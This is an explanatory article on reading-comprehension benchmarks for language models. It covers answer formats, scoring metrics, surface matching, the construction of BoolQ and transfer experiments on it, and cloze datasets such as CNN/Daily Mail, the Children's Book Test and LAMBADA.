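# Yes/no questions and other reading-comprehension tests for language models: what their scores measure

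## What is a reading-comprehension test, and what is surface matching?

A reading-comprehension test for a computer system consists of texts, questions about them, and a list of accepted answers. The system receives a text and a question and produces an answer, which a scoring program compares with the list. Researchers borrowed the method from schools, where pupils have long answered questions about a text to show that they understood it. Most systems that researchers test this way today are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or fill in a gap.

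*A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) begins its history of the field with QUALM, a program Wendy Lehnert built in 1977 to answer questions about stories. It dates the field's rapid growth from 2015, when a way of generating questions automatically gave researchers enough data to train neural networks on the task. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021) counts more than 80 new datasets for question answering and reading comprehension that appeared between 2019 and 2021.

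### The parts of an item

The unit of such a test is the item: a passage, a question, any answer options, and the answer counted as correct. The correct answers of all the items together make up the answer key. Here is a short invented passage:

> Ines carried a box of pears to the market on Tuesday. Rain emptied the square before noon, and she took the box home as heavy as it had been that morning. In the evening her brother Paulo made jam from the fruit.

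Test makers could turn it into items in at least five formats.

| Answer format | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Did Ines sell any pears? | No |
| Span | What did Ines carry to the market? | "a box of pears" |
| Cloze | "After a wet day, ____ cooked the pears." | Paulo |
| One correct option | Why did Ines sell nothing? (a) Her pears were bad. (b) The rain drove the customers away. (c) She arrived too late. | (b) |
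| Several correct options | What happened on Tuesday? (a) The square emptied. (b) Ines came home with all her pears. (c) Paulo went to the market. | (a) and (b) |

A span is a stretch of text that the system copies from the passage. A cloze question is a statement with a word or name removed, which the system must fill in. In a multiple-choice question, the wrong options are called distractors and are meant to attract a system that has not understood the passage. Well-known datasets include BoolQ, which has yes/no questions that people typed into a search engine; ReCoRD, which has cloze questions about news articles; and MultiRC, which has questions with several correct options. In the free-answer format, the system writes its own answer. This format is the closest to ordinary conversation and the hardest to score, because most questions have many acceptable answers.

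The formats overlap. Of the 57 reading tasks that Zeng and colleagues collected, 29 fitted more than one of the usual categories. ReCoRD was one of them, because its questions are cloze questions and its answers are names from the passage.

A yes/no item is very similar to a question about textual entailment. A text entails a statement if a reader would infer from the text that the statement is true. The passage about Ines entails "Ines sold no pears." Entailment is looser than logical proof. Ines might have sold one pear and put a stone in its place, but nobody reads the story that way. Entailment also runs in only one direction, since "Ines sold no pears" does not entail that it rained.

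### How scoring works

Accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly. A system that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of 70%. How good that is depends on the answer key. If the correct answer to 60 of the 100 questions is "yes", a program that always replies "yes" scores 60% without reading anything. The score from always giving the most common answer is called the majority baseline, and the system with 70% beats it by only ten points.

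Span answers need a finer score than right or wrong, because they can be partly right. Suppose the answer key has "a box of pears" and a system answers "pears". Under the usual rules, which Zeng and colleagues set out, the scoring program drops articles and punctuation, then counts the remaining words.

- Precision is the share of the system's answer that is right. Its one word is in the key, so precision is 1/1.
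- Recall is the share of the right answer that the system found. It found one word of "box of pears", so recall is 1/3.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 1/2.

Exact match (EM), the share of questions answered entirely correctly, gives no credit for "pears". Neither measure accounts for meaning. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the correct answer is "a cat in the garden" and the system answers "a dog in the garden". Two of the three words left after removing articles match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. This wrong answer gets a higher F1 than "pears", which most people would accept.

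The same formulas work for questions with several correct options. A system that picks all three options in the last row of the table has a recall of 1, a precision of 2/3, an F1 of 0.8, and an exact-match score of 0.

### Answering without understanding

Consider two questions about Ines:

- Who carried a box of pears to the market on Tuesday?
- Did Ines sell any pears?

The first question repeats the opening sentence almost word for word. A program can answer "Ines" by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and returning whatever is in the place of "who". This works without any information about what a market is. For the second question, the same program finds "Ines" and "pears" in the passage but no form of "sell". To answer it, a reader has to notice that the box weighed as much on the way home as in the morning, infer that nothing had been taken out, and connect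 this with the fact that people take fruit to market to sell it.

The first question can be answered by surface matching, which means finding an answer from shared words, word order or answer type, without working out what the text implies. Answer type helps because a question that begins with "when" needs a date. If the passage contains only one date, that date is a good guess whatever the rest of the question is about.

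Early systems were designed to rely on shared words. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a program from 1999 that treated questions and sentences as unordered sets of words and chose answers based on the words they shared. It was right 30% to 40% of the time on stories for third- to sixth-grade pupils. Modern systems learn from examples, so they can pick up this method without being programmed to use it, wherever it helps them answer the training questions.

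In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) examined twelve datasets and found that large parts of them could be solved from the first few words of the question and the similarity between question and passage. Baseline systems did markedly worse on the remaining questions, which more often required background knowledge or combining several sentences.

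In SQuAD, a popular span dataset whose questions crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, 53% of the words in a question also occur in the passage, according to *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025). For OneStopQA, a multiple-choice dataset, the figure is 46%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the answer to a question can depend on the words it doesn't share with the passage.

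A more telling check is to remove the words that the question and the text share. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test in which a system must find one relevant sentence in a long, irrelevant text. In one item, which *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) reproduces, the sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To link the two, the system must know that the opera house is in Dresden. Modarressi and colleagues report that the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models in the test, fell from 99.3% to 69.7% as the surrounding text grew longer. The model made the connection almost every time when the text was short, so it did not depend on shared words to understand the sentence. Its difficulty was in finding that sentence among thousands of others.

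### Levels of comprehension

If surface matching is not comprehension, something has to be said about what is. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, turned to the psychology of reading and to an influential account of it, the construction–integration model. In that account a reader represents a text at three levels:

1. The surface structure is the words and phrases and the grammar that joins them.
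2. The textbase is the set of statements the text makes, with local links between them, such as which person "she" refers to.
3. The situation model is a coherent picture of the whole situation. It joins the statements to each other and to what the reader already knows, along the lines of time, space, cause, intention and the objects involved.

Many psychologists hold that comprehending a text consists of building a coherent situation model of it. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) describes a 1993 experiment by Albrecht and O'Brien that supports this view. Readers noticed at once when a sentence clashed with something from much earlier in a story, even though it fitted the sentences next to it. They could do so only if they had kept track of the whole story as they read.

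Sugawara and colleagues illustrate the levels with a children's story in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps and wanders off into a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" is a surface-structure question because the reader needs only the subject of the first event. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" is a textbase question because the reader must work out who "she" is and recognise the climb as an escape. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" requires a situation model because the reader must imagine a different course of events and see that the princess would soon be caught.

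The answer format limits the level of comprehension a question can test. The princess story doesn't contain the words "she would be caught", so the third question cannot be a span question. Rogers and colleagues conclude that the span format suits complex questions about what a text states, but hardly suits questions about interpretation, the author's intentions, or anything left unstated. A span question can still require a situation model, as when it asks why something happened and the text gives the cause three paragraphs earlier.

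Cloze questions about names have the same limit. Choosing the right name may require carefully tracking who did what, which is textbase work, but the answer is always just a name. Rogers and colleagues add that the writer of a cloze question has little control over what fills the gap. It may be a relation found only in that passage, or a common phrase or well-known fact that a system could supply without the passage.

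Yes/no questions and multiple-choice options have no such limit, because the test maker can put any statement into them. "Would the princess have got away if her mother had been awake?" is a good yes/no item at the third level. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions tended to need a broader range of reasoning than span questions. But a blind guess at a yes/no question is right half the time, and multiple-choice options can give the answer away.

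A question can be easy even if its format allows hard questions or it was written to test a deeper level of understanding. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa acknowledge that a system might answer their own second question by looking for the only place in the story that fits "where". In their position paper, they also judged, without counting items, that most existing datasets have difficulty testing the situation model at all.

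### Defining comprehension before testing it

Even a question that needs a situation model tests only a small part of that model. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that the field went wrong here. Dataset makers had seen that easy questions could be answered by matching words, so they looked for harder ones that required several steps of reasoning, arithmetic or common sense. Dunietz and colleagues compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look difficult, which works some of the right muscles, but only by accident.

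They argue that the difficulty of the questions a system can answer is a poor measure of how useful the system is. A program that helps with legal claims has to extract the facts that bear on the claim, and the client does not care whether a fact takes no inference or seven steps of it. Looking for hard questions also leaves gaps, because people do not think to ask about what they find obvious. If a dog called Rover runs outside in a story, feels the rain and runs back in, hardly anyone would ask where Rover is at the end, but a system that cannot answer that question has not understood the story.

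Test makers should first list what a reader must understand, then write questions to cover it. For stories, Dunietz and colleagues propose four groups of questions: where people and things are, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. They chose these because research suggests that human readers attend to the same four things, and they offer these four groups as a minimum.

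They also ran a small experiment using two stories from RACE, a dataset of English exams for Chinese school students. They wrote down what a reader should understand from each story and turned this into 201 multiple-choice questions, in 98 groups that each asked for the same information in at least two ways. They then tested XLNet, a strong language model of the time, after further training on RACE.

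| | Single questions | Whole groups correct |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 37% | 20% |
| Two human readers (average) | 96% | 93% |
| Chance | 15% | 4% |

The same model scored 81.75% on RACE. The drop reflects both a more systematic choice of content and harder wrong options. Dunietz and colleagues wrote many of the wrong options to attract a model that matches words, using words that appear near the question's words in the passage. The results for whole groups of questions are cleaner evidence. A model that got each question right 37% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 14% of pairs entirely right. XLNet got 20%, which suggests that few of its correct answers came from a consistent understanding of the story. These results cover only two stories and a model from 2019, and current models are far stronger.

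*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models, and its first recommendation is still to define what is being measured. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% gave such a definition, though nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to.

Dunietz and colleagues object in particular to datasets such as BoolQ, whose makers collected the questions first and then looked for passages. Because the people who typed the questions had never seen the passages, each question covers only a small part of what its passage says, and a system can answer it while missing the rest.

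The reply is that people actually wanted to know these things. People might never ask a question invented to test a machine, whereas a system that answers search questions well is useful to people who search. Dunietz and colleagues agree that answering common queries is a valuable application in its own right, but they object to treating the score as a measure of how well the system understood the passages.

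Rogers and colleagues distinguish information-seeking questions from probing ones. They see merit in both but warn against relying too much on the word "natural". Google searches are not a representative sample of the questions people ask each day. Searchers also tend to keep their questions simple because they don't expect a search engine to handle complicated ones, and by one estimate nearly half the questions in Google's Natural Questions dataset are ambiguous. A search question also becomes much more like a probing one once a dataset maker pairs it with a single passage, because the system must then answer from a passage that the person asking didn't choose.

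## Why are people's own yes/no questions hard to answer from a text?

Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built *BoolQ* from search queries because they wanted a test of inference that did not depend on how inventive its writers were. In older tests of textual entailment, crowd workers read a text and wrote statements that followed from it or contradicted it, and earlier research suggested that most of these statements could be judged with only surface-level reasoning. People using a search engine do not know the answers to their questions and are not trying to write a test. Clark and colleagues found these questions harder than they had expected.

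### How a search query became a test item

Clark and colleagues adapted the procedure that produced Google's Natural Questions. It had five steps:

1. A program picked out queries that were long enough and began with one of 13 words: *did, do, does, is, are, was, were, have, has, can, could, will* or *would*.
2. The question stayed in only if Google listed a Wikipedia page among its first five results.
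3. An annotator who had not yet seen the page decided whether the question was good, meaning that it was comprehensible and unambiguous and asked for factual information.
4. The annotator searched the whole article for a passage with enough information to answer the question. If there was none, the annotator marked the question "not answerable" and it dropped out.
5. The annotator marked the answer as "yes" or "no".

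One example is "Is Destin FL on the Gulf of Mexico?" According to the passage, the city is on a peninsula between the Gulf and a bay, so the answer is "yes".

The procedure yielded 13,000 questions. Clark and colleagues added 3,000 yes/no questions from Natural Questions itself and divided the total into 9,400 for training models, 3,200 for comparing versions of a model during development, and 3,200 for the final test score. The average question has 8.9 words and the average passage 108. About 62% of the answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score about 62%, the majority baseline.

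These steps also limit what BoolQ can measure. Annotators for Natural Questions rejected 14% of the queries as bad questions, according to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), so the vaguest queries never reach the test. BoolQ also leaves out questions with no answer in Wikipedia, so a system never has to recognise that a passage is insufficient. A later version, BoolQ-3L, does test this. *SCENE* (2023) reports that "I don't know" is the correct answer to a third of BoolQ-3L's 4,906 validation items.

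Clark and colleagues gave models only the chosen passage from each article. This kept the text short enough for the models of the time and left out other paragraphs that might support the opposite answer. It also removed the need to find the right paragraph in a long article, which is often the harder part of answering a question.

### Six ways to get from the passage to the answer

Clark and colleagues sorted items by the reasoning that a reader needs. (They updated the dataset afterwards, so the shares are approximate.)

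In 38.7% of items, the reader only has to recognize a paraphrase. For example, one question is "Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame?", and the passage mentions his induction into the Pro Football Hall of Fame in 2015. The reader needs to know only that induction makes someone a member. These items come closest to being answerable by matching words, but shared words are not enough even here, because a sentence about Brown narrowly missing the Hall of Fame would share the same words with the question.

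Another 11.8% of the questions require the reader to use an example or a counter-example. For "Are there any nuclear power plants in Michigan?", the passage mentions three nuclear plants that supply about 30% of the state's electricity. The reader can answer yes by assuming that these plants are in Michigan. That assumption is reasonable but not logically certain, and many BoolQ answers rest on small inferences of this kind.

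Factual reasoning, at 8.5%, requires a fact from outside the passage. The question "Was designated survivor filmed in the White House?" is about a television series that, according to the passage, was filmed in Toronto, Ontario. The passage doesn't mention that the White House is in Washington, so the reader has to know this to answer "no".

A further 8.5% are implicit, meaning the passage would make no sense if the answer were different. For example, "Is static pressure the same as atmospheric pressure?" comes with a passage about how aircraft designers try to bring the pressure in the static pressure system as close as possible to atmospheric pressure. No sentence compares the two terms, but if they meant the same thing, designers would not need to bring the pressures closer, so the answer is "no".

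In 6.6% of items, the reader infers the answer from what the passage leaves out, which Clark and colleagues call a missing mention. One example is the question "Did Bonnie Blair's daughter make the Olympic team?" Blair was an Olympic speed skater, and the passage covers her daughter's skating up to the 2018 United States Olympic trials. If the daughter had made the team, the passage would surely have mentioned it, so the answer is "no".

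The remaining 25.9% require other kinds of inference from a stated fact. For example, a reader can answer no to "Is the sea snake the most venomous snake?" after reading that the inland taipan's venom is, drop for drop, the most toxic of any snake's.

Answers that rely on a missing mention are the least secure of the six types. Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021), in *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, gave new annotators 2,378 of the development questions, each with about 500 words of the article, and the annotators judged 13% of them unanswerable. One was "Do US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia?", where the article never mentions Australia. Silence about Blair's daughter is informative because anyone telling her story would report it if she had made the team. An article about Nintendo 64 games could omit Australia whether or not they worked there. Some of the 13%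 may be unanswerable because Rosenthal and colleagues used a different snapshot of Wikipedia, in which some passages could have changed.

### Three explanations for the difficulty

So paraphrase is enough for fewer than four items in ten. Clark and colleagues suggest several reasons, and some hold up better than others.

The difficulty starts with how people phrase their questions. Someone who wants Barack Obama's date of birth types "When was Obama born?" and hardly ever "Was Obama born in 1962?" If people ask about simple facts in other ways, they keep yes/no questions for more complex matters.

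The questions only partly support this. Clark and colleagues classified 200 of them, and 30% asked for a fact about one particular thing, such as "Is the Arch in St. Louis a national park?" Entertainment and nature/science were the most common topics, at 22% each. The question about nuclear plants in Michigan is simple, but answering it takes inference because the writer of the passage was explaining where Michigan gets its electricity and had no reason to say outright that the state has nuclear plants.

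QuAC, a dataset of question-and-answer dialogues, offers a better account of when people choose the yes/no form. To build it, Choi, He and colleagues (2018) paired crowd workers as student and teacher. The student saw the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article and the title of one of its sections, then asked questions about that section, which only the teacher could read. Yes/no questions became significantly more frequent as the dialogues went on. Choi and colleagues attribute this to students knowing too little at first to formulate them. A yes/no question contains a guess that the asker wants to check. "When was Obama born?" contains almost no guess, and any biography answers it directly. Few articles address the particular guess a searcher has made, so the reader has to work out what the article implies about it.

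Clark and colleagues also point to the rarity of negation in both questions and passages as a source of difficulty. If passages often contained sentences like "The Sharks have never won the Stanley Cup", a system could get many "no" answers by recognizing paraphrases. But the passage for "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" records that the team reached the finals once and lost. The reader has to know that a team wins the cup by winning the finals, and infer that a team that lost its only finals has never won the cup.

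Clark and colleagues don't count negations, but there is indirect support for the claim that they are rare. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) reports that in seven of eight other datasets, 0.8% to 16% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 23% to 30% in general English. The ten randomly chosen BoolQ items that Clark and colleagues print are also consistent with the claim, though ten is a very small sample. Six have the answer "no", and none of those six passages simply denies what the question asks. For "Is Saving Private Ryan based on a book?", the passage describes a screenwriter's script, loosely based on the lives of real brothers. Negations are rare in the questions partly because the first-word filter excluded queries beginning with "isn't" or "doesn't".

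The explanation with the widest consequences is that people searching for an answer have not seen the passage that contains it. Crowd workers who write questions with the passage in front of them tend to borrow its words. *TyDi QA* (2020) reports that its questions, whose writers had not seen the answers, shared substantially fewer words with the text around the answer than questions in two datasets whose writers had. Those two datasets also relied on translation, which may account for some of the difference.

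Clark and colleagues add that answering these questions is easier than inventing them. Few people could write a good missing-mention question on request, but most can recognise that the passage about Blair's daughter answers the one they have been given. This is a persuasive argument that such questions are hard to write to order, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. StrategyQA, described below, consists of questions written to order, and most of them need several unstated steps of reasoning.

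A searcher who knows little about a subject may also not realise that the answer depends on something the question leaves out. Rosenthal and colleagues found this problem in the BoolQ question "Do you need to say check in chess?" According to the article, players customarily announce check in informal games but rarely in formal competitions. Both "yes" and "no" are therefore right, but BoolQ accepts only one.

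### What the first models could do

The words a BoolQ question shares with its passage don't give away the answer. Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted clues, on measures such as how many words the question and passage have in common. It did no better than always giving the more common answer, which is correct for 62.17% of the development items.

The more often the question's words occurred in the passage, the more likely the answer was "yes". But a clue like this improves on always guessing "yes" only if it picks out a group of items in which "no" is more common. Even when the question and passage shared no words, 51% of the answers were "yes", so word overlap didn't help. Topic didn't help either, because the share of "yes" answers ranged from 54.5% for sports to 87.5% for fictional events. Subtler cues did exist, and BERT, a language model described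 below, scored 66.7% when it saw only the passage.

Clark and colleagues then tried stronger models. Models have since passed these 2019 results, but they are still useful evidence about which skills the questions require. They started with a recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word and carries information forward. Trained on BoolQ alone, with only 9,400 examples to learn from, it reached 69.6% on the development items.

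The remedy was transfer, which means training the model on a larger, related dataset before training it on BoolQ. Clark and colleagues tried eight datasets with the same network.

| First training | Type of task | Accuracy on BoolQ development items |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.6% |
| RACE | Multiple-choice reading comprehension | 68.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Telling right answers from wrong ones | 69.8% |
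| Quora question pairs | Spotting paraphrases | 71.3% |
| QNLI | Deciding whether a sentence contains the answer | 71.4% |
| Yes/no questions from MS MARCO | Answering yes/no questions from web text | 71.4% |
| Natural Questions | Choosing the paragraph with the answer | 72.8% |
| SNLI | Entailment between sentences | 73.2% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment between sentences | 75.6% |

The datasets that look most like BoolQ, with questions about whole paragraphs, helped little or not at all, and RACE lowered the score. RACE's passages are stories and short essays, and many of its questions are about the author's intentions or a character at a certain moment, while BoolQ's questions are about the world in general. The best results came from MultiNLI, which contains 392,000 pairs of sentences instead of questions about paragraphs. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second,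 contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

The other major ingredient was BERT, a much larger Google model that had already learned from Wikipedia and thousands of books, mainly by filling in missing words. Clark and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI and then on BoolQ, and compared the versions on the test items:

| Model | Accuracy on test items |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 62.3% |
| Recurrent network | 67.5% |
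| Recurrent network, after MultiNLI | 74.2% |
| BERT | 76.7% |
| BERT, after MultiNLI | 80.4% |

The corresponding human score was 90%, measured on 110 items. Clark and colleagues were surprised that training on MultiNLI still added nearly four points to a model already pretrained on so much text. It helped most when training items were scarce. With only 1,000 BoolQ items, BERT gained almost ten points.

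### Why contradictions mattered

Clark and colleagues think that MultiNLI's chief advantage lies in its examples of contradiction. The taipan item shows why such examples would help. The statement that the taipan's venom is the most toxic of all contradicts "The sea snake is the most venomous snake", although neither contains the word "not". To answer "no", a system has to recognize that two positive statements cannot both be true. Training on paraphrases or on choosing a paragraph instead teaches a system to tell relevant texts from irrelevant ones, but a passage that answers "no" is just as relevant as one that answers "yes".

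They tested the idea by removing one type of pair from MultiNLI at a time and retraining the recurrent network. Accuracy on the development items fell from 75.6% to 74.8% without the neutral pairs, to 72.9% without the contradictions, and to 73.0% without the entailments. Removing any one type takes away about a third of the data, so the loss of data cannot explain why the neutral pairs mattered so much less. MultiNLI had raised BERT's accuracy on the same items from 78.1% to 82.2%, but removing the contradictions erased almost all of that gain, leaving accuracy at 78.4%.

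This is good evidence that contradictions were necessary for the gain from MultiNLI, but entailments were equally necessary for the recurrent network. It apparently needed the contrast between the two. Contradictions were not sufficient either, since SNLI also has them and helped much less. Clark and colleagues attribute this to SNLI's narrow subject matter, as its sentences come from photo captions.

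Later experiments with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, also show that training on entailment datasets, which include contradictions, helps prepare a model for BoolQ, but training on other tasks that require demanding inferences works nearly as well. In *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021), RoBERTa without prior training on another task scored 62.17% on BoolQ, exactly the majority baseline on the development items. Training first on MultiNLI raised the score to 75.9%, and ANLI, a harder entailment dataset, raised it to 76.8%. Cosmos QA, a multiple-choice test of common-sense reading, raised it to 74.3% without any entailment labels, while DuoRC, a question-answering dataset about film plots, left it at 62.17%. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) studied 110 pairings of first and second tasks and likewise found that datasets requiring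 complex inference, including Cosmos QA, tended to help most.

### Yes/no questions in other datasets

Yes/no questions vary greatly with who writes them and what the writer has seen. For *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers were shown two Wikipedia paragraphs and had to write questions that required both. Yang and colleagues introduced the yes/no form for questions that compare two things, because other forms can let a system answer from one paragraph. For example, a system can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from the paragraph about Iron Maiden alone, but it needs both paragraphs to answer "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" Yes/no answers made up 6% of a sample of 100. These questions reliably require reasoning because the workers wrote them to, but the reasoning is nearly always the same, which is to find one property of each thing and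 compare them.

QuAC is closer to BoolQ, since the student cannot see the text and asks questions to learn something. About a quarter of its 98,000 questions are yes/no. Clark and colleagues still do not count these as naturally occurring, because Choi and colleagues chose the articles the students had to ask about.

The questions in *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) come from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Human editors received about ten web passages for each query and wrote an answer in their own words. Roughly 7% of the queries are yes/no questions. One is "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", about student aid in Ontario, and a passage lists citizens, permanent residents and protected persons as the people who qualify. An editor can answer that it depends on the newcomer's status, which BoolQ's yes/no format doesn't allow.

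The answer is "yes" for 80% of the yes/no questions in QuAC and 80% of those that Clark and colleagues extracted from MS MARCO. Rosenthal and colleagues report the same figure for the answerable yes/no questions in TyDi QA. A system with 81% accuracy on any of these sets would do only one point better than always answering "yes", whereas on BoolQ it would do about 19 points better.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of medical research articles, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The passage is the article's abstract without its conclusion. In this example, atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, occurred in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who did not, and the answer is "yes". The people asking these questions knew the answers because they had done the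 studies, but the questions are still difficult because the system has to draw the researchers' conclusion from their results. In a sample of the questions, 96.5% required reasoning about numbers. The answer can also be "maybe". One person working without the conclusions scored 78%, and the best model of 2019 scored 68%.

Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, took the opposite approach to BoolQ and had people write difficult questions. For the StrategyQA dataset, they gave each crowd worker a term from Wikipedia, such as "silk", and the intended answer, but no passage, so workers had no text to borrow wording from. To answer the question in the title, a system must decide to look up when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, then compare the dates. Geva and colleagues rejected any question that at least four of five existing models, or all three models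 in a second group, answered correctly. They retrained the second group on new questions as they came in, so that workers could not keep reusing a successful pattern. More than half of the questions failed this check. Two experts examined 100 accepted questions and found that 81% needed several steps that the question did not spell out.

Geva and colleagues kept the answers balanced by adjusting how often they asked for questions with the answer "yes". In BoolQ, the balance resulted, without being adjusted, from the questions people searched for, the Wikipedia passages and the annotators' judgments.

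| Dataset | Who wrote the yes/no questions | What the writers had seen | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Google users | No set text | 62% |
| QuAC | Crowd workers acting as students | A section title and the article's first paragraph | 80% |
| MS MARCO | Bing users | No set text | 80% |
| PubMedQA | Medical researchers | Their own study | 55%, plus 11% "maybe" |
| StrategyQA | Crowd workers | A term and the required answer | 46% |

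StrategyQA's method also has drawbacks. A complete item cost four dollars, and the dataset has only 2,780 questions. Some are questions that nobody would seriously ask, such as "Would a monocle be appropriate for a cyclop?" The selection of questions also depended on the models available at the time. Four of the five models used to check the questions had been trained on BoolQ, so StrategyQA leaves out many questions that this training was enough to answer.

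## What does a fill-in-the-blank question test?

People were needed at every stage of making BoolQ, but a program can make a fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, question almost unaided. The program takes a sentence someone has already written about a text, removes a word or name, and uses what it removed as the answer. This method let researchers produce hundreds of thousands of reading-comprehension questions for the first time. What the questions test depends on which sentence the program uses and which word it removes. It also depends on which questions researchers discard, and they disagree about how to choose those.

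### Turning news summaries into questions

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 articles from the CNN website and 220,000 from the Daily Mail's. Both outlets summarise each article in a few bullet points that use new words. A program made more than a million questions by replacing one name at a time in a bullet point with a gap, and the article served as the passage.

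A system might fill such a gap without reading the article. One question, made from a Daily Mail headline, was "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast ____". Any program that has learned which words tend to follow each other in the Daily Mail will answer "cancer".

Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced the names with codes. A program gave one code to all the expressions in an article that referred to the same person or thing. It shuffled the codes every time it loaded an item, so no code had a lasting meaning. In the question "Producer ____ will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", Clarkson's name became "ent212", and the answer changed from "Oisin Tymon" to "ent193". People who remembered the news about Clarkson, a British television host, could have answered the original question from memory, but they would need the article to answer the coded version.

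Replacing names with codes prevents a system from relying on prior knowledge, but the system can still use the words that question and article share and how often each name occurs. In 30.5% of the CNN items, the correct answer was the name that occurred most often in the article. These clues weaken Hermann and colleagues' conclusion that performance on these questions measures reading comprehension.

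### What a simple classifier could do

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, tested how many questions a classifier could answer from such clues. It scored each name in the article on eight kinds of clue, including how often the name occurred, how early it first appeared, whether the one or two words beside it matched those beside the gap, and how close it was to the question's other words.

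The classifier answered 67.9% of the CNN test questions correctly, while Hermann and colleagues' best neural network answered 63.8%. The most useful clue was the match between neighbouring words. Removing it lowered accuracy on the development questions from 67.1% to 60.5%. Removing the name's frequency lowered accuracy to 63.7%, and removing any other single clue lowered it by less than two points.

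Chen and colleagues also built a neural network, which reached 73.6%. They then read 100 CNN items to see what each one required and how well the two systems did.

| What the item requires | Items | Classifier correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the same words around the gap and around the answer | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising one sentence as a paraphrase | 41 | 32 | 39 |
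| Using a partial clue, such as a few shared words | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cannot be answered, because the program mixed up the names | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous, or too hard for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |

More than half of the items require at most recognising a paraphrase, and only two require information from more than one sentence. The neural network's advantage came almost entirely from recognising paraphrases and using partial clues. These skills go beyond matching words, but they are a small part of understanding an article.

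The last two rows contain 25 of the 100 items, which limits scores to about 75%, apart from lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues' network had already reached about that score, so a later model could hardly raise it by reading better. Some of the items are unanswerable because of the codes. In one, a rapper cancels a show for a group that the program had given two different codes, so the group in the question seems not to appear in the article.

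A hundred items is a small sample, and the people who classified them had also built the systems. But *NewsQA* (2016) also describes the task as mostly recognising textual entailment between article and question, and notes that the strongest models nearly matched people on it. Chen and colleagues still thought the questions were valuable for training models because there were so many.

### Which word goes missing

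*The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Children's Book Test, which uses stories instead of news. For each question, a program took 21 consecutive sentences from one of 108 free children's books, removed a word from the last sentence, and offered ten candidate answers from the text, normally all the same type of word.

In one item, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that Mr. Cropper is set against her. Cropper then drives her home and is charming to her, and she feels relieved. The last sentence is "She thought that Mr. ____ had exaggerated matters a little." Either name fits grammatically, and the passage mentions Cropper more often. To choose Baxter, the reader has to remember who gave the warning and see why Esther now doubts it.

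Hill and colleagues left the names as they were because they wanted to encourage models that combine background knowledge with the text, which Hermann and colleagues had tried to rule out. Both choices are reasonable, but scores on the two tests don't mean the same thing.

Hill and colleagues also varied the type of word that the program removed, and the results differed greatly from type to type:

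| | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 82% | 83% | 71% |
| Recurrent language model | 42% | 56% | 82% | 79% |
| Memory network | 67% | 63% | 69% | 70% |

The recurrent language model matched people on verbs and beat them on prepositions, but it was 40 points behind on names. The words beside a gap usually determine which preposition belongs there, whereas a name depends on what happened earlier in the story. The memory network came closer to people on names by storing a short window of text around each mention of a candidate and looking up the most relevant window. People who read the story beat both systems on names, but those who saw only the last sentence got 52%.

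Most items in the Children's Book Test don't require the wider story. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) cites Hill and colleagues' own analysis of a sample. People could often guess the missing word from the last sentence alone, and in about a fifth of cases they couldn't guess it even with the whole passage.

Paperno and colleagues solved this by filtering short passages from unpublished novels, where the task is to guess the last word. They kept a passage only if two people in turn guessed the word after reading the whole passage, and none of up to ten other people, with three guesses each, guessed it from the last sentence alone. About one in 25 of the passages that people saw met both conditions, which left 10,022.

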